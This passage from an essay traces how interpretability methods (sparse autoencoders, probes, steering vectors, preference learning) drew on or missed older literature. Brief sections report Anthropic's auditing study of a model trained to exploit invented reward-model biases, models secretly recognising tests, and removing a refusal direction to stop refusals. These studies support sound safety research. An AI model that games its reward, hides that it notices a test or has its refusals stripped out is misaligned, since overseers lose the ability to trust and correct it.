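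Statisticians call this shrinkage. Jianqing Fan and Runze Li analysed it in 2001 and proposed a penalty that stops growing once a strength is large. Engineers often used the simpler remedy of selecting the directions with the penalty and then refitting their strengths without it.

In February 2024, the language model researchers Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey described the problem as "feature suppression" and reduced it by fine-tuning autoencoders after training. In April, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the gated autoencoder, a method close to what the engineers had done. It determines which features are active separately from how strong they are, as Mudide and colleagues explain.

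OpenAI's researchers removed the penalty in June 2024 by adopting the TopK rule, which Makhzani and Frey had published in 2013. The rule also lets researchers set the number of active directions directly, instead of adjusting a penalty to reach it. But it gives a simple activation as many directions as a complicated one. A later variant, BatchTopK, keeps the largest strengths across a batch of activations, so the number can vary from one activation to another.

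Nobody could have used TopK to interpret large language models in 2013, so the eleven-year gap overstates the delay. Counted from Conjecture's report, the delay was about 18 months, and for shrinkage it was about 14. The delay still mattered, because people spent those months training and studying autoencoders with a known defect.

### One pass or several

Costa and colleagues warn that a single-pass encoder is certain to find the right directions only if those directions overlap very little. One of the works they cite for this is the paper that introduced TopK.

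In 2010, Gregor and LeCun had shown that a simple encoder does poorly even when someone gives it the dictionary and trains it on correct answers from a slow solver. Their solution was to let the encoder correct itself over several rounds:

*c ← max(0, Sc + Wh)*

Here *W* reads the activation *h*, and *S* adjusts each strength for the interference from the others. Take again the three arrows 120 degrees apart and the activation *3v₁ + 2v₂*. With the arrows themselves as weights, the first pass gives strengths of 2, 0.5 and 0. Since any two arrows have a dot product of −½, each active arrow lowers the reading of the others by half its strength, and *S* adds that half back. The update for the first two strengths, while the third stays at zero, is

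*c₁ ← 2 + ½c₂, c₂ ← 0.5 + ½c₁*

The next rounds give (2.25, 1.5), (2.75, 1.63) and (2.81, 1.88), and later rounds approach the correct strengths of 3 and 2. In a trained network, gradient descent learns *S* and *W*, so a few rounds can be enough.

In November 2024, Charles O'Neill and colleagues used compressed sensing theory to prove that the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder can't always find the right feature strengths, even when a better algorithm can. Encoders that use several rounds of computation followed in 2025 and 2026. Bricken and colleagues had chosen the weak encoder deliberately, so ignorance doesn't explain this delay well.

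### How many directions anyone can recover

Even a perfect search may have no single right answer to find. With the same three arrows, and with negative strengths allowed,

*3v₁ + 2v₂ = v₁ − 2v₃*

Both sides use two arrows and give exactly the same activation, so the activation alone cannot show which pair produced it.

A standard result says when this can't happen. Let *μ* be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, that is, the largest absolute value of their dot product. If an activation is an exact sum of *k* directions, and

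*k < ½(1 + 1/μ)*

then that sum is the only one with so few directions, and common algorithms will find it. For the three arrows, *μ* is 0.5 and the right side is 1.5, so the guarantee covers only one active direction.

Overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions. The Welch bound, published in 1974, gives the least overlap possible for *m* directions in *d* dimensions:

*μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))*

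Valentin and colleagues applied this theory to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. For a dictionary of 4,096 directions, the bound gives

*μ ≥ √(1792/(2304 × 4095)) ≈ 0.0138*

The right side of the recovery condition is then at most 36.8, so even for an ideal dictionary the guarantee covers no more than 36 active directions. If the dictionary grows without limit, *μ* can't fall below about 1/48, and the guarantee covers at most 24. Valentin and colleagues ran their experiments with 20, 40 and 80 active directions, and only 20 is within these limits. The dictionaries they learned with K-SVD were also far from ideal. Some pairs of directions were almost identical, which puts *μ* close to 1, and the guarantee then covers at most one active direction.

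The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still succeed despite these numbers. With the three arrows, banning negative strengths rules out *v₁ − 2v₃* and makes the answer unique again, though *μ* is still 0.5. The condition also depends only on the worst pair in the dictionary, which may never be active together. When the condition isn't met, researchers have to find out by experiment whether recovery fails.

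Learning the dictionary from data is harder still. Valentin and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Alexander Jung and colleagues in which, under simplifying assumptions, the number of samples needed grows at least with the square of the number of directions. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary had 256 times as many directions as their smallest, so by this rule it would need about 65,000 times as much data, but they trained both on the same 8 billion activations. The large dictionary may still have had enough data, since the small one may have had far more than it needed, but the gap is a reason to check whether training a large dictionary twice produces the same directions.

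### Two runs, two dictionaries

A method is identifiable if enough data determine its solution, so that repeated training gives the same answer. In January 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. When they trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The overlap was greater for the older autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for those with TopK. Switching from L1 to TopK, which fixed shrinkage, therefore seems to have made the dictionaries less stable.

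This is a serious problem for enumerative safety, because if each run finds many features the other misses, neither list is complete. It matters less to someone who only wants one or two useful directions. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as one practical way of dividing up the activations, not as the list of features the model really uses.

Xiangchen Song and colleagues were more optimistic, arguing in 2025 that TopK autoencoders can be quite stable if one trains them carefully and compares their directions. But in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders with identical directions can rebuild every activation equally well and still differ in which directions they activate, as in the example of the two sums of arrows.

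Francesco Locatello came to the problem from research on entanglement, which Casper had accused safety researchers of reinventing. In 2019 he and his colleagues showed that no method can separate the underlying factors in data without assuming something about the factors or the data. Sparsity is one such assumption, but it helps only if the data satisfy it and the directions are distinct enough.

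### Repairs from the older theory

Costa and colleagues built matching pursuit into the autoencoder. Their encoder uses the dictionary as its weights, so the autoencoder needs half as many parameters as a standard one. The encoder also handles overlapping directions well, because it subtracts each direction's share before choosing the next, which leaves little for a near-duplicate to match.

Costa and colleagues tested the new autoencoder on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The directions in its dictionary overlapped more overall than those in the one-step designs, but the ones it chose for any single image overlapped less. It tended to start with a direction that looked like a whole digit and then add pen strokes to correct it, an order the other designs didn't show. They also tested it on large vision models, but MNIST images are very different from the activations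 of a language model. Each extra step also requires another comparison with the whole dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK autoencoder:

- They allowed negative strengths. Standard TopK permits only positive ones, so it often learns a direction and its opposite as separate entries, which wastes space and creates the largest possible overlap.
- They penalised overlap between directions that are likely to be active together. For each input they took the set *S* of the 80 strongest candidates, twice the number allowed, and added a small multiple of *(1/|S|) Σᵢ≠ⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ)²* to the training loss. The classical condition applies to every possible set of directions, and there are far too many to check.
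- They replaced the one-step encoder with Gregor and LeCun's design, run for five rounds.

They then trained each version several times with different random starts. All the dictionaries had 4,096 directions for 768-dimensional data, with 40 active at a time. To compare two runs, the table gives the number of directions active in both divided by the number active in either. A value of 0.4 means that about 23 of the 40 were the same, whereas two random choices of 40 would share fewer than one on average.

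| Version | Artificial data, random directions | Artificial data, clustered directions | Pythia-160M (language) | DINOv2 (vision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| With negative strengths | 0.487 | 0.393 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| With overlap penalty too | 0.487 | 0.497 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| With five-round encoder too | 0.997 | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

The old theory worked very well on artificial data. The full set of changes raised agreement from 0.113 to 0.997 and cut the reconstruction error from 0.447 to 0.001. The recovery condition also proved cautious. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest overlap is usually around 0.19. At that overlap, the condition guarantees recovery for only about three active directions, but the autoencoder recovered 40.

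On a real language model, negative strengths alone gave the best agreement between runs. The five-round encoder did slightly worse than plain TopK, though it rebuilt the activations more accurately, with an error of 0.148 against 0.166. Nelson and colleagues infer that the remaining obstacle is training, since the encoder is capable enough. But they made the artificial data by adding up 40 directions, and nobody knows whether a language model's activations have that form. If they don't, there may be no single right dictionary for repeated runs to agree on.

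The repairs didn't make the features much more useful either. On Pythia-160M, classifiers that used only a few features were 90.9% accurate with plain TopK and 90.8% accurate with the five-round version. In a test of removing misleading correlations from a classifier, plain TopK scored 0.381 and the five-round version scored 0.293.

### Comparisons with simple methods

An autoencoder with low error can still make a model much worse at predicting text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that when an autoencoder's version of the activations at one layer replaces the originals, the model usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Nanda thought this was probably right, but said it was hard to convert the loss in performance into computing power accurately. Most papers had reported the same losses on a scale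 that made them look small.

In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford, including Geiger and Potts, published AxBench, which tests how well different methods detect a concept in text and steer a model towards it. The concepts came from the labels of existing autoencoder features, which should have favoured the autoencoders. They tested the methods on two Gemma-2 models, and another language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 2 for how well they combined the concept, the user's request and fluent writing.

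Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, while autoencoder features scored 0.165. Adding the difference between the average activations for text with and without the concept scored 0.239, so the autoencoders trailed prompting by much more than they trailed this other activation method. For detecting the concept, though, the difference in averages was among the best methods, and the autoencoders were far behind.

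Part of the steering result came from choosing the wrong features. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov later showed that a feature can respond to a concept in the input without making the model write about it. When they chose features by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues gave autoencoders a better chance at detection by testing them on 113 classification tasks under conditions where a good list of features might help, such as scarce examples, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Autoencoder features won on some tasks, but a toolkit that included them did not consistently beat one made only of ordinary classifiers.

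Google DeepMind's team got a similar result on a problem closer to safety, recognising when a user intends harm. An ordinary probe on the whole activation was almost perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) that were not in its training data. A classifier limited to a few autoencoder features did much worse on new kinds. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving this research lower priority. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders.

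MIB, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and a large group from both communities published in April 2025, is a more mechanistic test. It uses interchange interventions to check whether a method can find the part of a network that holds a particular step of a computation. A method from Geiger's group that learns the right directions from examples did best. Autoencoder features did no better than the model's own neurons, which need no extra training.

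Thomas Heap and colleagues questioned the evidence that the features were meaningful. They trained autoencoders on transformers that had random weights and no training, and had a language model describe the features. By the usual automatic scores, these features were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. A random network still passes on information about which words are in its input, so an autoencoder can find sensible patterns that come from the text. A good score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

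### Which failures the theory predicted

The older theory clearly predicted that the method would underestimate feature strengths, that it would have difficulty separating overlapping features in one pass, and that separate runs would produce different dictionaries. Someone who took the theory seriously in 2022 could have avoided the underestimates with a known remedy, and would have trained every dictionary twice before interpreting it.

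It partly predicts another fault, which David Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption in 2024. Suppose that a model represents "animal" and "cat" as perpendicular directions *a* and *c*, each of length 1, and that text about a cat produces the activation *a + c*. A dictionary containing *a* and *c* needs a strength of 1 for each, so the penalty is *2α*. Training can lower the penalty by replacing *c* with *(a + c)/√2*. The same activation then needs only one strength, √2, and the penalty falls to about *1.41α* with no loss of accuracy. But the "animal" direction is now inactive for cats, so a researcher who uses it to detect animals will miss every cat. Chanin and colleagues found this fault in real autoencoders, where a feature for words that begin with S might ignore the word "short".

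Nelson and colleagues' guarantee of recovery does not cover cases where one concept implies another, because it holds only if two inputs can share any one feature and no others. Two texts about cats, for example, always share "animal" as well. Only experiments could show how often this causes trouble in a language model.

The older theory was much less informative about the comparisons that led Google DeepMind to change course. Recovery theory covers whether an algorithm can find the directions that produced the data, assuming they exist, but not whether any of them will match a concept like harmful intent. An ordinary probe is trained on labelled examples of that concept and can use the whole activation, so it could outperform even a perfect dictionary. The weak results of the repaired autoencoders on practical tests fit this explanation, though Nelson and colleagues tested only one small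 language model.

Critics of saliency maps had warned about random networks, though sparse coding theory contained no such warning. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that some popular kinds of saliency map hardly changed. Their paper was among the criticisms that had undermined trust in saliency maps. Mechanistic interpretability researchers had reason to know this test and could have applied it to their first dictionaries in 2023.

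These researchers had read and cited much of the older literature, but they missed its warnings because they adopted its algorithms faster than its conditions and checks. Closer reading would have brought better autoencoders sooner, but it probably wouldn't have made autoencoders the best tool for detecting or steering a concept that someone can already name.

### Where the features helped

The case for dictionary learning is stronger when nobody knows in advance what to look for. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* (2025) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. The researchers first taught it that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, have 52 biases. These biases were invented, and one was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47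 of them, and it also exploited the other five. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model.

Two teams had sparse autoencoders and quickly found features related to the biases, which led them to the objective. A third team succeeded without autoencoders by searching the training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model and failed. The features clearly helped, but they weren't necessary for anyone who had the training data, which outside auditors often won't have.

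Researchers also learned new things about how models work. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a close variant of the autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" became active before it began the second line. Changing those features made it write a different line that led to a different rhyme. This was strong evidence that the model planned its rhymes, and the researchers didn't need to label examples of planning beforehand. They estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

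### The laboratories in late 2026

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would judge its work by measurable progress on real problems. In his talk, Nanda cited an Anthropic investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model could sometimes detect that it was being tested, and Anthropic needed only a simple difference between activations to study this.

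Anthropic still works on sparse autoencoders. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. But some of its newer methods no longer rely on a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description replaces the list of active features, and people can read it directly. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Kantamneni had led the comparison on 113 tasks the year before.

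Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved away from its original aim of completely breaking networks down into interpretable parts. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring what models think but don't write. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on translating activations into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

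Some researchers now doubt that dictionary learning was needed at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of Goodfire, argued that he and Olah had misread their original example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these had one main function. Goodfire followed with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

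Shone and Dunlap (2026) provided independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In *Part 2* (2026), they reported that single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, though they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. This agrees with the MIB result that autoencoder features had no advantage over neurons.

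Less favourable evidence comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction may therefore involve a very large number of neurons, even if each one is easy to understand.

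The two sides could both be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need to compress information, but not in MLP neurons. If so, Yun's team and many later researchers applied dictionary learning in the right place, while Conjecture and Bricken's team, who began with the MLP layers, were trying to untangle neurons that were already mostly readable.

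## Probes, steering vectors and learning from human preferences

Activation patching and dictionary learning reached alignment research mostly through people who had read the earlier papers. That may be unusual, so this section looks at three more methods: probing activations, steering a model by adding vectors to its activations, and training a model on people's preferences. Among the best-known alignment papers on these methods, the one on probing engaged least with the older literature and the one on preferences most.

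### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe can classify activations almost perfectly even if the model never uses the information. For example, an activation that records every word of a sentence also determines how many vowels the sentence contains. A probe could learn to predict that number even if no later layer uses it.

A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Its high accuracy then reveals little about the model.

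They devised control tasks to measure this capacity, and tried them on ELMo, a 2018 language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be number 12 and "run" always number 3. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The measure they proposed is

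*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same on the real task, but the largest is nearly as good at memorising random labels as at predicting grammar. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't help, leaving the large probe with a selectivity of 4.1. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real labels and 93.0 on the random ones.

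Selectivity can also change which part of a model looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because single words are easier to recognise there.

Control tasks don't test whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the output. Control tasks can also give misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that gets its answers by prompting a language model. It scored 74.48% on random labels. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but the other experiments suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has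 the activations. Thousands of memorised labels take many bits to send, even if the final accuracy is high.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have since adopted these methods. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) teaches control tasks, and new papers adapt them. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on a bracket-matching task were 100% accurate, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 24%, the accuracy possible from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier activations work more often, so a probe could do well by learning only their position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of their main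 probes beat the controls.

### Looking for truth without labels

In 2022 these controls were three years old, and one of the most discussed alignment papers of the year did without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows even when it writes something false. An ordinary probe needs labels, and people can't label questions whose answers they don't know. The team's method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses logic instead:

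1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the activation for each version. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, *p⁺* for "Yes" and *p⁻* for "No", by minimising

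*loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models on ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. When absurd answers were added to the start of the prompt for one of the models, UnifiedQA, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

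Casper included the paper among his examples of reinvention. He found the approach promising and described his objections as nitpicks. He said that Burns and colleagues called their classifier a probe without discussing the research on probes, that others had already trained probes without labels, and that "contrastive probing" would have been a clearer name. He also preferred "self-supervised" to "unsupervised", since the method needs pairs of true and false statements. The paper's reference list contains none of the standard work on probing, which supports his objection about the missing literature.

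In March 2023, Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* showed that the missing comparisons mattered. Roger tested probes with random weights and no training, and on some easy datasets they averaged 75% accuracy. This is partly because CCS can't determine which of its two groups is the true one, so the evaluation uses whichever assignment scores better, and no probe can score below 50%. CCS still did much better than the random probes, but the right baseline was well above 50%.

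Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time excluding the directions it had already found. More than 20 orthogonal directions did about as well as the original, and he concluded that CCS would have trouble singling out the model's beliefs. One of the method's inventors agreed that future work needed the random baseline but doubted this conclusion, because many directions can carry the same information. For example, if all true statements sit at (1, 1, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, −1), each coordinate separates them perfectly, though all three carry the same feature.

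Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, raised a more basic objection in December. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a fruit. Suppose that a probe outputs *p⁺* = 1 and *p⁻* = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The loss is then

*(1 + 0 − 1)² + 0² = 0*

This is the best possible score, and it has nothing to do with truth. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find it, so the team ran experiments with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. CCS was meant to work out whether each review was positive, but its accuracy fell to 50%, while many of the probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the team instead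 inserted a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion.

The consistency term also seems to contribute little. Burns and colleagues had reported that a simpler method, which uses only the main direction of variation among the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations, was 70.1% accurate, barely less than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods mostly gave the same answers and that the simpler one also learned the random words.

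### Whether the known controls would have helped

Comparing against an untrained probe would have immediately shown that the 50% baseline was misleading. Probing researchers had used random baselines since at least 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that researchers adopted them after finding that many probes seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones. Those baselines randomised the network instead of the probe, but anyone who knew them would easily have thought of Roger's random probe.

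Hewitt and Liang's control is harder to apply to CCS, which uses no labels that could be randomized. The nearest equivalent is to put a random property into the text itself, as the "Banana" experiment did. Burns's team could therefore have taken a strong hint from the older paper, but not a ready-made test. Farquhar and colleagues don't cite Hewitt and Liang, and appear to have arrived at the experiment from their own theorem. They do compare their result to Locatello's 2019 theorem, which comes from the entanglement literature that Casper had urged safety researchers to read.

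The delay was short, about three months for the random probes and a year for the random words, but the omission had no visible benefit. Burns and colleagues used logical consistency instead of labels because they worried about models that know more than their supervisors, and someone who had read every paper on probing could have had the same worry.

Later results on CCS are mixed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) supports the general idea. In models trained to make deliberate errors in some contexts, probes fitted where the models were truthful still worked well where they weren't, with or without labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that the original tests all had equal numbers of each answer, and that CCS performs worse when the numbers are unequal. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*,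 Schouten and Bloem (2025) got accuracies ranging from 100% to near chance on nine datasets. Their reformulation of CCS solves for the direction exactly, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights, but accuracy stays about the same. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that a newer method, which also needs no human labels, scored 90.9% on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for CCS.

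### From word arithmetic to steering

A steering vector changes what a model does instead of testing what its activations contain. The idea goes back to word embeddings. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that one can solve analogies by adding and subtracting them:

*v(king) − v(man) + v(woman) ≈ v(queen)*

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used such differences to edit embeddings. They subtracted the vectors of paired words such as "he" and "she" and took the main direction of variation among the differences as a gender direction. They then removed that direction from the vectors of words like "programmer" to reduce stereotypes.

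In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues applied vector arithmetic to a language model's activations and used the name "steering vector". They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and used gradient descent to find a vector that, when added to the activations, made the model write a chosen sentence almost word for word. Adding the difference between the average vectors for positive and negative reviews to a sentence's vector changed the sentence's sentiment about as well as systems built for that task.

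The next year Alexander Turner and colleagues, who were alignment researchers, removed the optimisation. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting words and adds the scaled difference to its activations on another text:

*h ← h + c(h(Love) − h(Hate))*

After this change, GPT-2 XL continued the words "I hate you because" with something affectionate. The team had earlier done something similar with a network that navigates mazes to find cheese, making it largely ignore the cheese by subtracting a "cheese vector". But they explained in the abstract of their activation addition paper how the method differed from earlier work that had learned steering vectors, so they were improving on a method they knew.

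*Representation Engineering*, by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, followed in October 2023. They collected pairs of texts that differed in a concept such as honesty, took the main direction of variation among the differences in activations, and used that direction to detect and control the concept. Belinkov addressed his complaint about five years of missing literature to Zou and Hendrycks. He called their work important in the same post, so he was objecting to how they treated earlier research, not to the work's value.

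The calculation is essentially Bolukbasi's, applied to the activations for whole texts instead of the embeddings of single words. Burns and colleagues had already used it as a simple alternative to CCS, and noted its similarity to Bolukbasi's method. Giulianelli's 2018 experiment with probe-guided changes to activations was another precedent. Zou's team studied a much wider range of concepts, including several that matter for safety, and tested the method on far more capable models. They could have done all this while knowing about the earlier work, and their incomplete discussion of it doesn't show that they had overlooked it.

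Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that critics of the older work on word embeddings soon found properties that looked interesting but had little connection with how well models performed, and that the geometry often reflected how common a word was more than what it meant. Farquhar's experiments suggest a similar problem with steering. If the texts in each pair differ in something more prominent than honesty, the main direction of variation may capture that instead.

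Another trap concerns the relation between probes and steering, and Schouten and Bloem explain it well. Suppose that honesty moves an activation along (1, 0), while formality moves it along (1, 1). A probe for honesty should ignore formality, so its weights must be at right angles to (1, 1), for instance (1, −1). But

*(1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1)*

Steering with the probe's weights therefore makes the text more honest and also less formal. The direction that best detects a concept and the direction that changes it are the same only if the other features are unrelated to the concept.

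Later researchers mostly refined how to compute the difference. Nina Rimsky and colleagues averaged it over many pairs of answers, which made it less dependent on the choice of words. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in each of 13 open chat models controlled whether the model refused harmful requests, and that removing it largely stopped the refusals. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used differences of averages to track traits such as sycophancy during training. Prompting easily outperformed such differences on the AxBench benchmark, and by 2026 using single neurons had become a rival method.

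### Learning from human preferences

Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. Preference learning deals with this by asking people to choose between two examples of behaviour and then fitting a reward model, a network that gives each example a score. If two examples have scores *r(A)* and *r(B)*, the usual assumption is that a person prefers A with probability

*P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))*

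For example, if A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the loss, −ln *P*, for the choices people made. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, since only the difference between them matters.

The formula is called the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already published it in 1929 as a way to rank chess players, and Bradley and Terry seem not to have known. This is a much clearer case of independent rediscovery than most of those on Casper's list. The rediscovery doesn't appear to have helped anyone, because the formula would have been just as useful if it had been credited to Zermelo.

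In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. In their version, people watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A reward model scored every moment of a clip and added up the scores. The system then learned to earn a high predicted reward, while people went on comparing new clips. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without anyone having to define a backflip.

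Christiano and colleagues were unusually explicit about the earlier work they drew on. They listed a long line of research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. They said their way of collecting feedback closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. They also credited the formula to Bradley and Terry, and compared it to the Elo ratings used in chess.

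Christiano's team described their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. Akrour's group had worked with small problems, where they could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of features chosen by hand. Christiano's team replaced this sum with a neural network, which let them handle robots with dozens of moving parts and Atari games without hand-chosen features. They also asked people to compare short clips, whereas Akrour's group had asked about complete attempts. Knowing what the earlier methods assumed probably made it easier to see which assumptions they had to drop.

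Learning from human preferences provides stronger evidence about scaling than dictionary learning does, because its effect on everyday technology was so large. OpenAI researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. In 2022 they reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same kind of training. Alignment researchers had taken an idea from a small academic literature, which they cited from the start, and made it part of how companies train nearly every chatbot.

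The formula has outlasted the original procedure. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed how to apply it directly to a language model's probabilities, without a separate reward model. By 2026 developers also relied heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, but they still used pairwise choices for qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as tone and helpfulness.

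## When a second discovery counts as confirmation

A second discovery can help confirm an empirical finding. If two teams report that language models fail in a particular way, the second report makes it less likely that the first came from a bug or an odd dataset. How much less likely depends on how independent the two pieces of work were, which is only partly a matter of whether the teams knew of each other. Inventing a method twice, as happened with the Bradley-Terry formula, shows that the idea was within reach, but it doesn't test a claim about the world or make the method more accurate.

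### What two reports are worth

Suppose that a team reports an effect 80% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, and that the odds are even before anyone looks. Bayes' theorem says to multiply the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

*one report: 0.8/0.2 = 4*

*two independent reports: (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64/0.04 = 16*

The odds that the effect is real rise to 4 to 1 (80%) and then to 16 to 1 (94%).

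Now suppose that half the time the second team simply gets the first team's outcome, because both use the same data or make the same assumption. If the effect is real, the second team repeats the first report with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it isn't, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. This gives

*two partly dependent reports: (0.8 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.72/0.12 = 6*

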